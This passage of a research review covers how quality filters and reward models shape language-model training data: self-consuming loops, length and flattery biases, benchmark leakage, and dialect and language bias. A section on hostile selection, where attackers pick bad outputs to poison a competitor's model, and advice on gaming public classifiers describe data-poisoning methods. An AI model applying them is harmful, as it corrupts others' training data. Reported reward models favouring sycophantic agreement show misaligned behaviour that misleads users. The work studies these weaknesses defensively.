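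Llama 2's success also looks less like self-improvement because the new information came from real articles. The model had trained on only an eighth of them, so choosing among its summaries also meant choosing among new articles. In the eigenvalue experiment, the model chose among answers for the same matrix, and its own choices produced no improvement.

A stricter threshold can also hurt. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied linear regression with a checker that accepts any answer within a distance δ of the true one. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, reducing δ first lowered the error and then raised it, because too few answers passed. Some randomness in the generated answers helped, because without it the answers that pass are mostly those the model already gets right, and training on them changes little.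 These results matter more for fine-tuning methods that freeze most of a model than for pretraining.

Their checker never makes a mistake, and with a tight enough threshold, each round of full training shrinks the original error by a constant factor. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues instead gave the checker an estimate of the right answer that could be wrong. At first, filtering improved the model by removing random errors, but over many rounds the model converged to the checker's estimate, including its bias. A stricter checker changed the speed of convergence but not the end point.

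The early gains can be large. The team trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The final digits looked about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degraded badly. The extra information came from the checker, so a developer who uses a quality score in this way is in effect copying the scorer's knowledge and errors into the model.

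### Many rounds of selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied selection by human preference instead of by a checker in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. If the next model trains on such a dataset, users have selected its training data without intending to.

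In the theory, a model produces n candidates, and somebody picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended from two items to n. A candidate x with reward r(x) wins with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)). The next model reproduces the distribution of the winners exactly. When n is very large, one round changes the model's distribution from p_t to

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r over p_t)

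Each round multiplies the probability of every text by e^(r(x)), and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. After t rounds, the probability of a text is therefore proportional to

p_0(x) × e^(t × r(x))

Reinforcement learning with a reward model has almost the same solution. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, β × KL, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The best possible result is proportional to p_0(x) × e^(r(x)/β), which matches the result of t rounds of selection when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1, and each additional round has the effect of weakening the penalty further, even though nobody has trained the model on the reward directly.

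If two kinds of text have rewards that differ by 0.5, a rater comparing them directly would choose the one with the higher reward 62% of the time. The table shows how quickly that kind's share of a model's output grows with repeated selection when each kind starts at half.

| Rounds | Best of two candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 67.9% | 81.8% |
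| 5 | 78.1% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 93.2% | 99.3% |

In the last column, the odds after t rounds are e^(0.5t) to 1, or 148 to 1 after ten rounds. By then, a kind of text that wins 38% of comparisons makes up less than 1% of the output. Choosing between only two candidates slows the process but leads to the same end point.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The process can therefore stop only when all remaining output has the same reward. In the example, the variance of the reward falls from 0.0625 to 0.0017 in ten rounds. Differences that don't affect the reward survive in theory, so a scorer that ignored subject matter would not change the balance of subjects.

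Few scorers are that neutral, as the team's experiment with CIFAR-10 shows. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and the selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an airplane, the output became almost entirely airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in the most likely class. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and their shares of the output became more and more unequal.

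These results depend on assumptions that pretraining doesn't meet. They assume that each model learns only from selected output of the previous model, that it copies that distribution perfectly, and that the reward never changes. Ten rounds would mean ten successive models with no new text from other sources. The results also depend on how the developer selects texts. If the developer keeps every text above a fixed score, a model that copies the selected texts perfectly produces only texts that pass, so the filter removes nothing after the first round. If the developer keeps the top tenth each time, the filter removes texts in every round and the narrowing continues.

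### What real data preserves

If each round also includes real data, the new distribution is a weighted average of the real data and the selected output. No kind of text can then fall below its share of the real data multiplied by the real data's share of the training set. For example, if half of every training set is real, a subject that makes up 1% of the real data will always make up at least 0.5% of the training set.

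In the example with two kinds of text and very many candidates, using half real data stops the favoured kind at 61%, instead of letting it approach 100%. This assumes that nobody filters the real half, but a pretraining filter normally scores all pages, whether people or machines wrote them. If the filter applied the same selection once to the real half in each round, the favoured kind would settle at about 71%. The loop still wouldn't collapse, because selection doesn't build up on text that comes fresh from the original source each round. However, a strict cut-off that removed all the real examples of some subject would remove the protection that real data gives that subject.

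Ferbach and colleagues also put a limit on the total shift. With n candidates and a ratio λ of selected to real data, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds

−log(1 − λ × (n − 1)), provided that λ < 1 / (n − 1)

With four candidates and 20% selected output, λ is 0.25 and the limit is 1.39 nats, the same as the shift from a single filter that keeps a quarter of the corpus. The condition requires selected output to make up less than 1/n of the training data, so the theorem is of little use when n is large. Real data can help even when the share of selected output is well above 1/n. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a mixture with one third selected output kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

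*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that the guarantees still hold when raters have different preferences, as long as the training data includes enough reference data.

### Selecting by more than one reward

Disagreement can even be useful. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, changed the selection step so that one reward decides with probability q and a second reward decides otherwise. Each round then multiplies the probability of a text by

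q × e^(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^(r₂(x)) / Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). If each reward strongly favours its own group of texts, the output settles into a mixture of the two groups, with a share close to q for the first. No real data is necessary.

The result depends on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose that reward 1 scores kind A 0.5 higher than kind B, and reward 2 does the reverse. When A is rare, the rule multiplies its share by about q × e^0.5 + (1 − q) × e^(−0.5). This is greater than 1 only if q is above 38%. If reward 1 is used less often than that, A disappears, just as it would under a single reward. With a gap of 3 instead of 0.5, A would survive at any q above about 5%.

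The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with rewards that each favoured one class. The diversity figure in the table is the effective number of classes, which is 10 if all classes are equally common and 1 if only one remains. The last column gives a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better.

| Rewards used for selection | Effective number of classes | Distance from real images |
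|---|---|---|
| One | 1.03 | 100.0 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 1.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, used 40% and 60% of the time | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, used equally | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Five, used equally | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Using several rewards equally clearly helped. But the split of 30% and 70% left almost exactly one effective class, where the theory's simplest case, which requires well-separated rewards, predicts about 1.8. Some combination of overlapping rewards, limited samples and imperfect training probably explains the gap. Developers therefore can't rely on a minor criterion to protect the texts it favours.

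In a small language test, the team retrained GPT-2 with two rewards that favoured different lengths of text. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the output lengths remained. Length is easy to measure and has only one dimension, so this is modest evidence about variety in written content.

The method also preserves only what at least one reward favours, and everything else shrinks with each round. For pretraining, the method suggests that a developer with several scorers might do better by using each one to select part of the corpus than by averaging their scores. Wettig's team tried something similar in a single round and got a lower benchmark average than when they selected by educational value alone. They measured only immediate performance, so the comparison doesn't show what would survive ten rounds.

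### Hostile selection

The same formula also describes an attack, in which the second reward belongs to the attackers. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform so that the competitor's next model learns from those outputs.

The effect depends on how the two rewards vary together. If attackers tend to favour outputs that ordinary users also like, the average reward for ordinary users still rises. If the two rewards are negatively correlated, that average may oscillate or fall. In the example with a gap of 0.5, attackers with exactly opposite preferences would have to make more than 38% of the choices to keep their preferred output from disappearing, and more than 62% for it to take over completely.

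Adding real data is only a partial defence. It still prevents any kind of text from vanishing, but the theory no longer guarantees that selected data will improve on the real data, and the average reward may end up lower. Pretraining filters rarely depend on users' clicks, so the closest risk there is probably people writing pages to suit a known scorer. The theory doesn't model that case, because it assumes that attackers can only choose among the model's outputs, not add their own pages.

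### Preferences that change with the model

All the theories so far keep each reward fixed, but people who read a great deal of machine-written text may come to like its style. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this effect. A list of numbers w describes what users currently prefer, and after each round it moves part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

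new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × (average features of the output)

Here β is the speed at which preferences adapt. Without real data, any single item can take over if it starts with a large enough lead. Selection makes it more common, exposure makes users like it more, and both effects strengthen the next round of selection. In the team's CIFAR-10 runs, a model whose users initially preferred airplanes produced more than 95% airplanes after 20 rounds, while one whose users initially preferred cats produced mostly cats.

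When 90% of each training set was real, the ten classes stayed nearly equal whichever preference the users started with. The researchers prove that enough real data always leads to a single stable outcome. At the strength of preference used in the experiment, however, their formula guarantees this only if selected output makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. They describe their bounds as worst-case, and the experiment is the better guide to what a real mixture might do.

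The choice of real data can matter as much as the amount. In one experiment, the goal was for four of the ten classes to each make up at least 8% of the output. A training set with 50% real data, spread evenly over the classes, left all four below 8%, while a set with only 33% real data met the target because its real data was concentrated in those four classes. A developer could similarly reserve part of a text corpus for rare subjects, but someone would first have to list them, and the web covers far more than ten subjects.

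Unlike a person's preferences, a quality scorer's don't change while its parameters stay fixed. But developers replace their scorers, and a new one may have been trained on text that the old one selected. Its standards could then drift towards the output of earlier models, much as a person's could. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

### Many models on one web

In most of this work, a single model learns from its own output, but machine-written web pages come from many models, and each developer trains on a mixture of their output. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe this as a network in which every model trains on its own real data and the output of certain others. The network returns to a stable state after a small disturbance if machine-written data has a small enough weight. How small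 depends on how the models are connected, because errors can grow as they travel around a loop of several models.

Training on one another's output also makes the models more alike. Mixing several models' text may well slow collapse at first, because each model has different gaps, but the shared text reduces those differences over time. The analysis leaves out selection, but *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) includes it and finds that even well-meant choices can have the opposite of their intended effect when models learn from each other. If most developers also used similar scorers, their filters would favour the same kinds of text, and one model's output would be less useful for filling the gaps in another's corpus.

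## Style and benchmark overlap mistaken for quality

Repeated selection pushes a corpus towards whatever the scorer rewards, which includes traits that have little to do with quality, such as a tidy, formal style and similarity to benchmark questions. Even a scorer without these biases would overrate the texts it ranks highest.

### Why top scorers disappoint

Suppose each text's score s is its true quality q plus an error e that has nothing to do with quality. A text can reach the top of the ranking because it is very good or because its error happens to be large, and most top scorers have some of both. If quality and error both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected quality of a text with score s is

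expected q = s × var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

where var stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, the expected quality is half the score.

For example, suppose both variances are 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The top 10% of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected texts score 1.755 × 1.414 = 2.48 above average. Their true quality is only 1.24 above average, and the other 1.24 is error. With a perfect scorer, their true quality would be 1.755 above average. With a stricter cut-off at the top 1%, the selected texts score 3.77 above average and their true quality is 1.88 above average. The gap between score and quality grows, but quality still rises, so random error alone can't explain why the top 5% of web text did worse than the middle bands in the Apple and Oxford experiments.

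Random error is also easy to reduce by averaging scores. With four scorers whose errors are independent, the error variance falls to a quarter and the true gain from the top 10% rises to 1.57. Systematic error is worse because it pushes every selection the same way. Suppose the whole error comes from a bias toward formal prose. The true gain is still 1.24, but the selected texts are now also 1.24 standard deviations more formal than the pool on average, which puts the average selected text above 89% of the pool in formality. Averaging four scorers that share this bias does not change either result. Systematic error is also predictable, so writers can exploit it.

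### Ordinary pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much a page's score depends on its presentation. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar NVIDIA classifiers, named after the models Mixtral and Nemotron, then scored both versions for educational value.

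| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Documents that crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts documents that scored 2 or less before the rewrite and reached the usual threshold of 3 after it. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%, but the difference is too small to matter here. Even 5% is a lot, because the filter rejects most pages.

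In one example, the score for a review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76 when the first-person account became a third-person report with a heading. The score for a blog post inviting readers to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, while the score for a classroom exercise on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. The researchers also sorted pages into 26 subjects, and the average score rose in every one.

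Some of the increase may be legitimate, because the instructions behind the FineWeb-Edu ratings give points for coherence and a clear style. But a rise of more than two points is hard to defend for the tea review, which teaches nothing more than before. Because a language model wrote all the new versions, the classifiers may also have responded to machine-written phrasing, not just to Wikipedia's format.

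The small classifiers' errors come partly from their training labels, which the judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, had set too high. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the judge's instructions, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the judge's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed a great deal after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

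Publishers who want their pages in training data can take advantage of this. The FineWeb-Edu classifier is public, so a publisher can score several versions of a page and post the one that scores highest. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so polishing the opening may be enough. An advertiser or propagandist could get worthless or harmful pages through the filter this way. Honest publishers have the same incentive. The heating engineer might get the radiator article accepted by cutting the chatty opening and adding headings, without improving the explanation. As more publishers do this, a formal style becomes a less reliable sign of good content.

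A developer can test for this weakness by scoring a few hundred pages before and after a rewrite that preserves their content. All three of these classifiers use the same embedding model, and all three gave the rewritten pages higher scores, so using several classifiers offers less protection than it seems to.

### Features that reward models overvalue

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of responses to prompts: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. In ordinary data these features occur together, since a long answer often has lists and jargon too. The team isolated each feature with pairs of rewrites:

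1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to strengthen one feature, for example by adding jargon.
3. It rewrites that version again to take the feature out.
4. The reward model scores the results of steps 2 and 3.

Both versions in a pair are rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should affect them about equally. The team made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority view of three people on each pair. It then tested four reward models and three judge models.

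The reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people chose it in 34%. They chose the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, compared with 21% for people. They also chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. Their strongest preference was for structure, which they chose in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, so a strong preference is not necessarily a bias. Reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but judge models chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

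Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise, because the people often disagreed with one another, especially about length.

The bias seems to come partly from the training data. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data, and the team examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one response had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The jargon signal is weak, and it may exist only because experts use more jargon and also give better answers. But the Bradley–Terry loss rewards any pattern that helps predict the choice, whatever its cause. On the isolated pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

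### Training on counterexamples

If the reward models learned these biases from their training data, fine-tuning them on different data should weaken the biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary comparisons. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

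| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Agreement | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The method always puts the feature in the losing response, so it trains the reward models to penalize the feature in general. This helps when people also dislike the feature. The reward models already matched people's preferences on structure, so the training probably made them worse there.

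### Editing a trained reward model

Overcorrection has also happened in released models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to maths problems, one wrong and one correct. The correct answer was either short (171 words on average) or long (477 words). An older model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, were less likely to choose it when it was long. A filter based on one of these newer models could reject a fully explained solution in favour of a short wrong one.

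The same tests found other biases in all five models. Starting a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, so a filter would tend to remove honest hedging. In 24–63% of cases where a user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred a response that agreed with the user, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Their scores also correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in some cases.

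Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. To find the direction that represents length, they took the difference between a reward model's average internal state on long answers and on short ones. They then removed the part of the model's state along this direction before it computed its score. In a test that picked the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The edit reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but it failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because weakening agreement with wrong suggestions also weakened agreement with right ones.

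That method needs someone to name the bias first. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, a September 2026 paper, present a method that chooses among several known biases for each new dataset. It changes only the reward model's final layer, which turns the internal state into a score:

1. Learn which patterns in the internal state correspond to named features, such as length, confidence, formatting and flattery.
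2. For each feature, work out how to change the final layer so that the score depends less on it, and limit the change so that accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly falls.
3. On a new dataset, measure which features affect the scores most, and apply the matching edits. This step needs no human labels.

The team tested five reward models and compared the method with retraining. The table shows the average share of pairs ranked correctly.

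| Test | Original | Best retraining method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gains are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest is on Arena-StyleConflict, which consists of human votes in which style favors the wrong response. The edited models had been wrong most of the time on this benchmark, and the gain only brought them to about the 50% accuracy that random guessing would give.

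The edits also changed what a language model learned. When the team trained the small model Qwen3-4B with an unedited reward model, its average response grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited version, it grew to only 285 words, and a judge model rated the responses slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. Edited scores also reduced wordiness in best-of-n selection. These tests used one reward model, which was among those that had improved most, and the judge may be biased. The most useful result for filtering may be that 100 responses from a new dataset were usually enough to choose the same edits as the full set.

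### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty for each token. The penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on the general knowledge test TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Both figures stayed about the same when the model was trained with the same reward model and no penalty, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging makes responses longer, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

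Adjusting scores for length across a whole pool can reduce length bias in the pool but worsen it in best-of-n selection, which compares responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction of this kind. It reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score in the pool from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

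The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. They recommend examining what the corrected model selects, and measuring length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. Developers can check a data filter the same way, by comparing the texts it keeps with those it rejects before any training.

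### Benchmark questions that pass the filter

Quality filters can also favour text that resembles the tests developers use to judge them. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models. They hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents and ranked all 100,000 with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in its top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently.

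The reason is probably that a benchmark question with a worked solution is formatted much like the instructions and simple explanations in the DCLM reference set. If such a page is already in the pool, a filter that keeps it in the top 5% increases its share of the corpus 20-fold.

One educational website has many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations, and its content is in the DCLM dataset. A search for exact matches found 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which used the DCLM classifier, and 1% in that of OLMo 1, which used a different classifier. The two corpora differ in other ways, and some matches mean little because the question is a stock phrase such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The experiment with hidden questions is better evidence that the classifier raises the share of leaked questions.

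### How much of the gain comes from overlap

Leaked questions probably account for only a small part of the gains from filtering. A 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its data than on the others. If leakage caused that whole difference, it would add 0.24 × 6.2, or about 1.5 points, to the overall score. The true effect may be smaller, because the questions that appear on the web may be easier. One of the Gaperon models showed the same 6.2-point difference, and nearly every other model showed some difference too.

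In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the DCLM classifier raised MMLU accuracy by 8.5 points, even though the team had first removed text from the pool that shared long word sequences with the test questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also found little direct overlap. In nine of twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of the questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data. The other three, including MMLU, had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, but these were shared passages, not leaked answers.

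Searches for shared words miss reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its later training data for reworded versions of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard method for removing benchmark text caught more than 6.5% of these rewordings. Together, the methods caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

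Training on reworded benchmark questions can raise a model's score even on the benchmark's other questions. The team fine-tuned models on data in which 4 examples in 10,000 were rewordings of questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10–11 points. In a related experiment with a larger share of rewordings, accuracy on a similar test didn't rise, which suggests the model had learned MuSR's format rather than a general skill. That evidence is weak, because the model scored close to random guessing on the similar test. The effect also varied in size between benchmarks, and it may be smaller in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

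It is also debatable whether every rewording counts as leakage. One of the MBPP matches is a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written for their own purposes. A model that learns from such code has learned some programming. MuSR's long invented puzzles are a better example of a test that should measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

Benchmarks can influence a filter even if the corpus contains none of their questions. The DCLM team, for instance, chose its reference set by benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that quality filters in general are implicitly tuned to benchmarks, because researchers keep adjusting the filters until the scores improve. This tuning probably accounts for more of the apparent gains than leaked answers do.

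### Reducing the influence of benchmarks

Removing benchmark text works best before the quality filter runs, because the filter multiplies the share of any benchmark text that remains. Removal catches word-for-word copies but, as the rewording results show, little else.

A developer can also use a classifier with broader criteria. Godey and colleagues trained theirs on ratings for accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and it didn't rank the hidden benchmark questions especially highly. The resulting models did worse than comparable ones on benchmarks, especially MMLU and HellaSwag, but a judge model generally preferred their continuations of ordinary text. It is unclear how much the classifier contributed to the lower benchmark scores. In an early test, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the top 10% of its selection did about as well on five benchmarks as those trained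 on FineWeb-Edu, and the team lists several training decisions that may have hurt the final models' performance.

Another safeguard is to choose the filter using one set of tests and report results on another, but this helps only if the two sets are different enough. When the Gaperon team deliberately added benchmark questions to the last stage of training, accuracy on CareQA, a test they had left out, rose from 39% to as much as 56%.

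## Dialects, languages and values favoured by the scores

Filtering by a score that favours formal prose can exclude whole groups of writers, because style and subject vary with where people live, how much schooling they have had, and which dialect or language they use. The scoring model's earlier training may also bias its scores.

### Which schools' newspapers passed

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, studied whose writing the 2020 GPT-3 filter favoured. They rebuilt the filter from its published description as a classifier that separates ordinary web text from books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and compared each school's average score with data about its area.

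Schools in richer, more urban and better educated places scored higher. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by about one percentage point for each of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
- four times as many students

Each of these effects is small, but they add up. A school in an entirely urban county, with a share of graduates 34 percentage points higher and home values four times as high, would score about 11 points above a school in an entirely rural county. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

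The subject of an article affected its score more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The main comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so part of the gap may come from what students chose to write about.

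The scores also matched other standards of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12, and the scores depended far more on the exam question than on the marks. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

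These figures describe one old filter. Newer classifiers use other reference texts, and the popular Reddit explanations in the DCLM set are much less formal than Wikipedia. In 2024 Wettig's team ran a similar audit of its own method, QuRating, comparing the selected texts by topic and by the writers' social roles and regions. QuRating scores four qualities separately, so this kind of audit can also show which score excludes a particular group.

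Small differences in average scores matter more when the cut-off is strict. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation below group A's.

| Share of group A that passes | Share of group B that passes | B's pass rate relative to A's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50% |

A difference that hardly matters when a filter keeps half the pool can therefore halve a group's relative share when the filter keeps 1%.

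### Reward models and African American English

African American English has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, speakers may leave out "is" where standard American English requires it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle the dialect. They converted the prompts and responses in 1,843 RewardBench examples into African American English, using rules that changed the grammar first and then the spelling.

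On average, the models identified the better response 4 percentage points less often in the converted texts. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model scored a refusal above a response that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that order in the converted version.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to a standard response than to its converted version. This pattern did not hold for text written by people. The team scored 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them tweets in African American English with a standard English rewrite. Nine models gave higher scores to African American English, six to the standard version, and two showed no clear difference. The tweets had no prompts and were unlike the data that reward models train on, which may explain the mixed results.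 But speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3 out of 5, so part of the penalty on converted texts may be for odd machine-made spelling.

Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model gave higher scores to replies in standard English. A filter based on these scores would leave few replies in the dialect. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what users want. Mire's team cites a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

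Newer results suggest no uniform penalty. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both varieties, each time with the same correct answer. Eight models' scores differed significantly between the varieties, but the direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems, and higher with African American English for logic and planning problems. All the differences were small.

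Elle's test changed only the prompt, so these differences are prompt offsets. They don't affect best-of-n selection, but in pooled selection they could change how many responses to each group's prompts are kept.

Judge models can have dialect biases too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on various traits, and gave tweets in African American English lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. The bias was stronger when a model compared two tweets side by side. This may be a drawback of building quality scores from comparisons, although the traits in the study don't measure a text's value for training.

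### Dialect in measures of surprise and novelty

A filter that treats low perplexity as a sign of quality would tend to remove dialect writing. Elle found that nine base models (models that have only been pretrained) all predicted African American English less well than standard English with the same meaning. Their loss was on average 0.56 nats per token higher, which corresponds to a perplexity about 75% higher. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also reports higher perplexity on dialects for a model trained on FineWeb, with the largest increase for Singaporean English.

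A novelty measure can have the opposite effect. Elle compared how two versions of the same problem, one in standard English and one in a dialect, would change a model's parameters. The two changes had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated texts in standard English. By this measure, a dialect version of a known text is more novel than a text on a different subject. But deleting 15% of the characters from the standard version gave a similarity of 0.36, so the measure can hardly distinguish a dialect from typing errors.

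### One threshold for many languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to text in lower-resource languages. They used four reward models and four judge models to score the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, with professional translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic had some of the highest average scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81.

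The models still ranked pairs well within each language, often with more than 90% accuracy, so a standard benchmark would not reveal the problem. But when the team set a single threshold for all languages at the median score, the share of responses that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. In one example, the worse of two responses to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.5 in English and +3.6 in Ukrainian, and only the Ukrainian version passed.

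The cause of the score differences between languages is not fully clear. Scores tend to be higher in languages where the model is less certain about the text, but differences remain after adjusting for that uncertainty. A developer who filtered multilingual fine-tuning data with the same threshold for every language would probably keep too many weak responses in Hindi and discard too many good ones in English.

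Adjusting the scores by a fixed amount for each language reduced the gap in pass rates by 60.9% on average. The rest of the gap remains partly because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. Keeping the same fraction of texts in every language instead makes the pass rates equal, but it assumes that every language's pool is equally good.

### English classifiers applied to other languages

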